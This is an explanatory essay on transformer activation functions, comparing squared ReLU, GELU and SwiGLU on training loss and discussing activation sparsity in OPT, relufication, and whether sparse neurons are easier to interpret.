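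Some recent models use a ReLU variant from the start, so ReLU-type neurons are not confined to old research models like OPT. Squared ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and the square of positive ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 uses it, as does the earlier Nemotron-H-8B, in which *BitSparse* (2026) measured 92.7% zeros.

In small ungated models, squared ReLU can outperform GELU. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model with each of three activation functions. The test loss was 3.290 with ReLU, 3.260 with GELU and 3.251 with squared ReLU. But squared ReLU also produced extreme activations, above 1,000 in one run, compared with a maximum of about 68 with ordinary ReLU.

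Squaring could also make neurons look more interpretable than they are, as SoLU can. If a neuron activates half as strongly for a second meaning as for its first under ReLU, squaring would reduce that ratio to a quarter, making the second meaning easier to overlook.

SwiGLU still does better than squared ReLU in larger models. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) compared the two at equal parameter counts and computation, using versions of the Nemotron-3 architecture with 1 to 30 billion parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into groups called experts and use only some experts for each token. They are also normalized, meaning that the weight vectors and the residual stream always have length 1.

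| Parameters | Training loss, squared ReLU | Training loss, SwiGLU | SwiGLU's advantage in training | SwiGLU's advantage on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.9946 | 1.9863 | 0.42% | 0.38% |
| 2B | 1.8648 | 1.8531 | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| 4B | 1.7573 | 1.7486 | 0.50% | 0.49% |
| 7B | 1.6849 | 1.6732 | 0.69% | 0.65% |
| 14B | 1.5772 | 1.5626 | 0.92% | 0.94% |
| 30B | 1.4682 | 1.4537 | 0.99% | 0.82% |

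A 1% difference in loss matters because reducing the loss further takes more and more compute. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that the gap at 30 billion parameters is equivalent to training 20% to 25% faster. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, which leaves a net advantage of 15% to 20%. They recommend SwiGLU as the default for their models.

This doesn't directly contradict Mirzadeh and colleagues, who compared ungated functions in a smaller model and mostly looked at accuracy on tests, where a 1% difference in loss would be hard to see. But they advise training a ReLU model "slightly longer", which could mean about a fifth more training at the scale of the largest nGPT model.

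The nGPT comparison also changed two things at once, since SwiGLU has both a gate and a smooth curve. Lyu and colleagues found that adding a gate speeds up training even when the activation function is still ReLU. In Shazeer's original experiment, ReGLU achieved nearly 80% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. If the same holds in large models, using ReLU in the gate would provide exact zeros and lose much less performance than removing the gate. Cetin and colleagues describe the advantage of smooth functions such as SiLU as "minor but consistent".

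### Mostly zeros, but few dead neurons

On average, 96% to 97% of activations in the OPT models' feed-forward layers are zero, and every layer has more than 90% zeros. This is compatible with Voita and colleagues finding dead neurons only in the first half of the network, because a neuron can be inactive on most tokens without being dead. For example, each neuron in OPT's later layers could be active on a random 3% of tokens. Then 97% of activations in those layers would be zero, but each neuron would still be active about 600,000 times over 20 million tokens.

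If 70% of the neurons in an early layer were dead and the rest were active on an average of 10% of tokens, the layer would have the same 97% share of zeros. The live neurons in OPT's early layers are rarely active, so the share in those layers is probably even higher.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that about half of OPT 6.7B's neurons were never active over the first 150 tokens of a Wikipedia text. If every neuron were active on a random 3% of tokens, only 0.97¹⁵⁰, or about 1%, would go unused. The researchers conclude that the model keeps reusing the same neurons within a text.

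That would be encouraging for interpretability, since a neuron that detects a topic should be active repeatedly in texts about it. But the random baseline assumes that all the neurons in a layer are equally active across all text. If half the neurons were active on 6% of tokens and the other half almost never, the average would still be 3%, and about half would go unused in any 150 tokens, whatever the text was about. A better baseline would take one token from each of 150 different texts. If these activated many more neurons than 150 consecutive tokens did, the reuse would depend at least partly on the content.

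### Does sparsity make neurons easier to interpret?

*ReLU Strikes Back* doesn't measure what any neuron means, but *Sparsing Law* lists interpretability among the benefits of activation sparsity. That expectation is understandable, since there are fewer neurons to examine if fewer are active on each token.

Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU gates used an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer on each token. They then added an L1 penalty, which increases the training loss in proportion to the size of the activations. At the strength they recommend, fewer than 30 neurons per layer were active on average, and accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% for the non-sparse model. Someone studying how the model processes a particular token would then have about 30 neurons per layer to examine instead of 911.

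They also found that the number of active neurons depends on the token. Fragments such as "doesn", whose continuation is usually predictable, activated the fewest neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. This suggests how the model distributes its computation, but not what individual neurons represent.

A rarely active neuron can still be polysemantic, so sparse activity within an expert doesn't establish *Turbo Sparse*'s claim that each of the expert's neurons has a different function.

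Sparsity can also arise for reasons unrelated to meaning. An untrained ReLU network has about half its activations at zero, because its random pre-activations are as likely to be negative as positive. The share rises during training, from about 50% to 82% in a 162-million-parameter model that *BitSparse* examined. Shvetsov and colleagues trace much of this rise to the first steps of training, when the later weights are still random and an active neuron mostly adds noise to the output.

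A single neuron is enough to show the effect. Suppose that its activation is a, its output weight v is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the correct output is y. The average squared-error loss is

½ × average of (va − y)² = ½(a² + y²)

The loss is lowest when a is zero, whatever the correct output is, so training pushes the activation down. Shvetsov and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for ReLU networks at the start of training. In their experiments, the weights drifted in the negative direction even when both the inputs and the correct outputs were random.

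The same drift occurs with GELU and SiLU. In the 124-million-parameter GPT models, 89.0% of pre-activations were negative with ReLU and 89.3% with GELU. The ReLU model had far more exact zeros, and at least in this comparison, almost all of that difference came from how the two functions treat negative inputs.

Relufication seems to work in much the same way. The distribution of pre-activations in Falcon and Llama barely changed during conversion, which suggests that the neurons kept their roles. For example, a GELU neuron with pre-activations of 3 on French, 2.5 on car parts and −1 on everything else would have activations of about 3.0, 2.5 and −0.16. If ReLU replaces GELU and the pre-activations stay the same, the activations become 3, 2.5 and 0. The neuron is now sparse, but it still responds to both French and car parts. Its explanation score might even improve, because a description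 no longer has to account for small negative values.

A stable distribution is only indirect evidence that neurons kept their roles, because the distribution for the whole layer would stay the same if two neurons exchanged roles. Kong and colleagues damaged a newer Llama model's grammar by removing the negative gate values of about 1% of its neurons. Relufication removes these values from every neuron, yet the model recovers most of its accuracy with further training. Some neurons probably adjusted to make up for the lost information, even if most kept their roles.

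No published study seems to have interpreted the same neurons before and after relufication. The experiment would be fairly easy because each neuron keeps its place in the layer, so researchers wouldn't have to search for its counterpart. They would need a control model with the original activation function and the same additional training, to separate the effect of ReLU from that of the new data. They should also score the original neurons with their negative activations set to zero. If those scores matched the relufied model's, any improvement would come from removing the negative values and not from a change in what the neurons detect.

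Even then, the result would apply only to converted models. The pre-activation distributions did diverge in the OPT models trained from scratch, so ReLU may have more influence on what neurons learn if it is used from the start of training.
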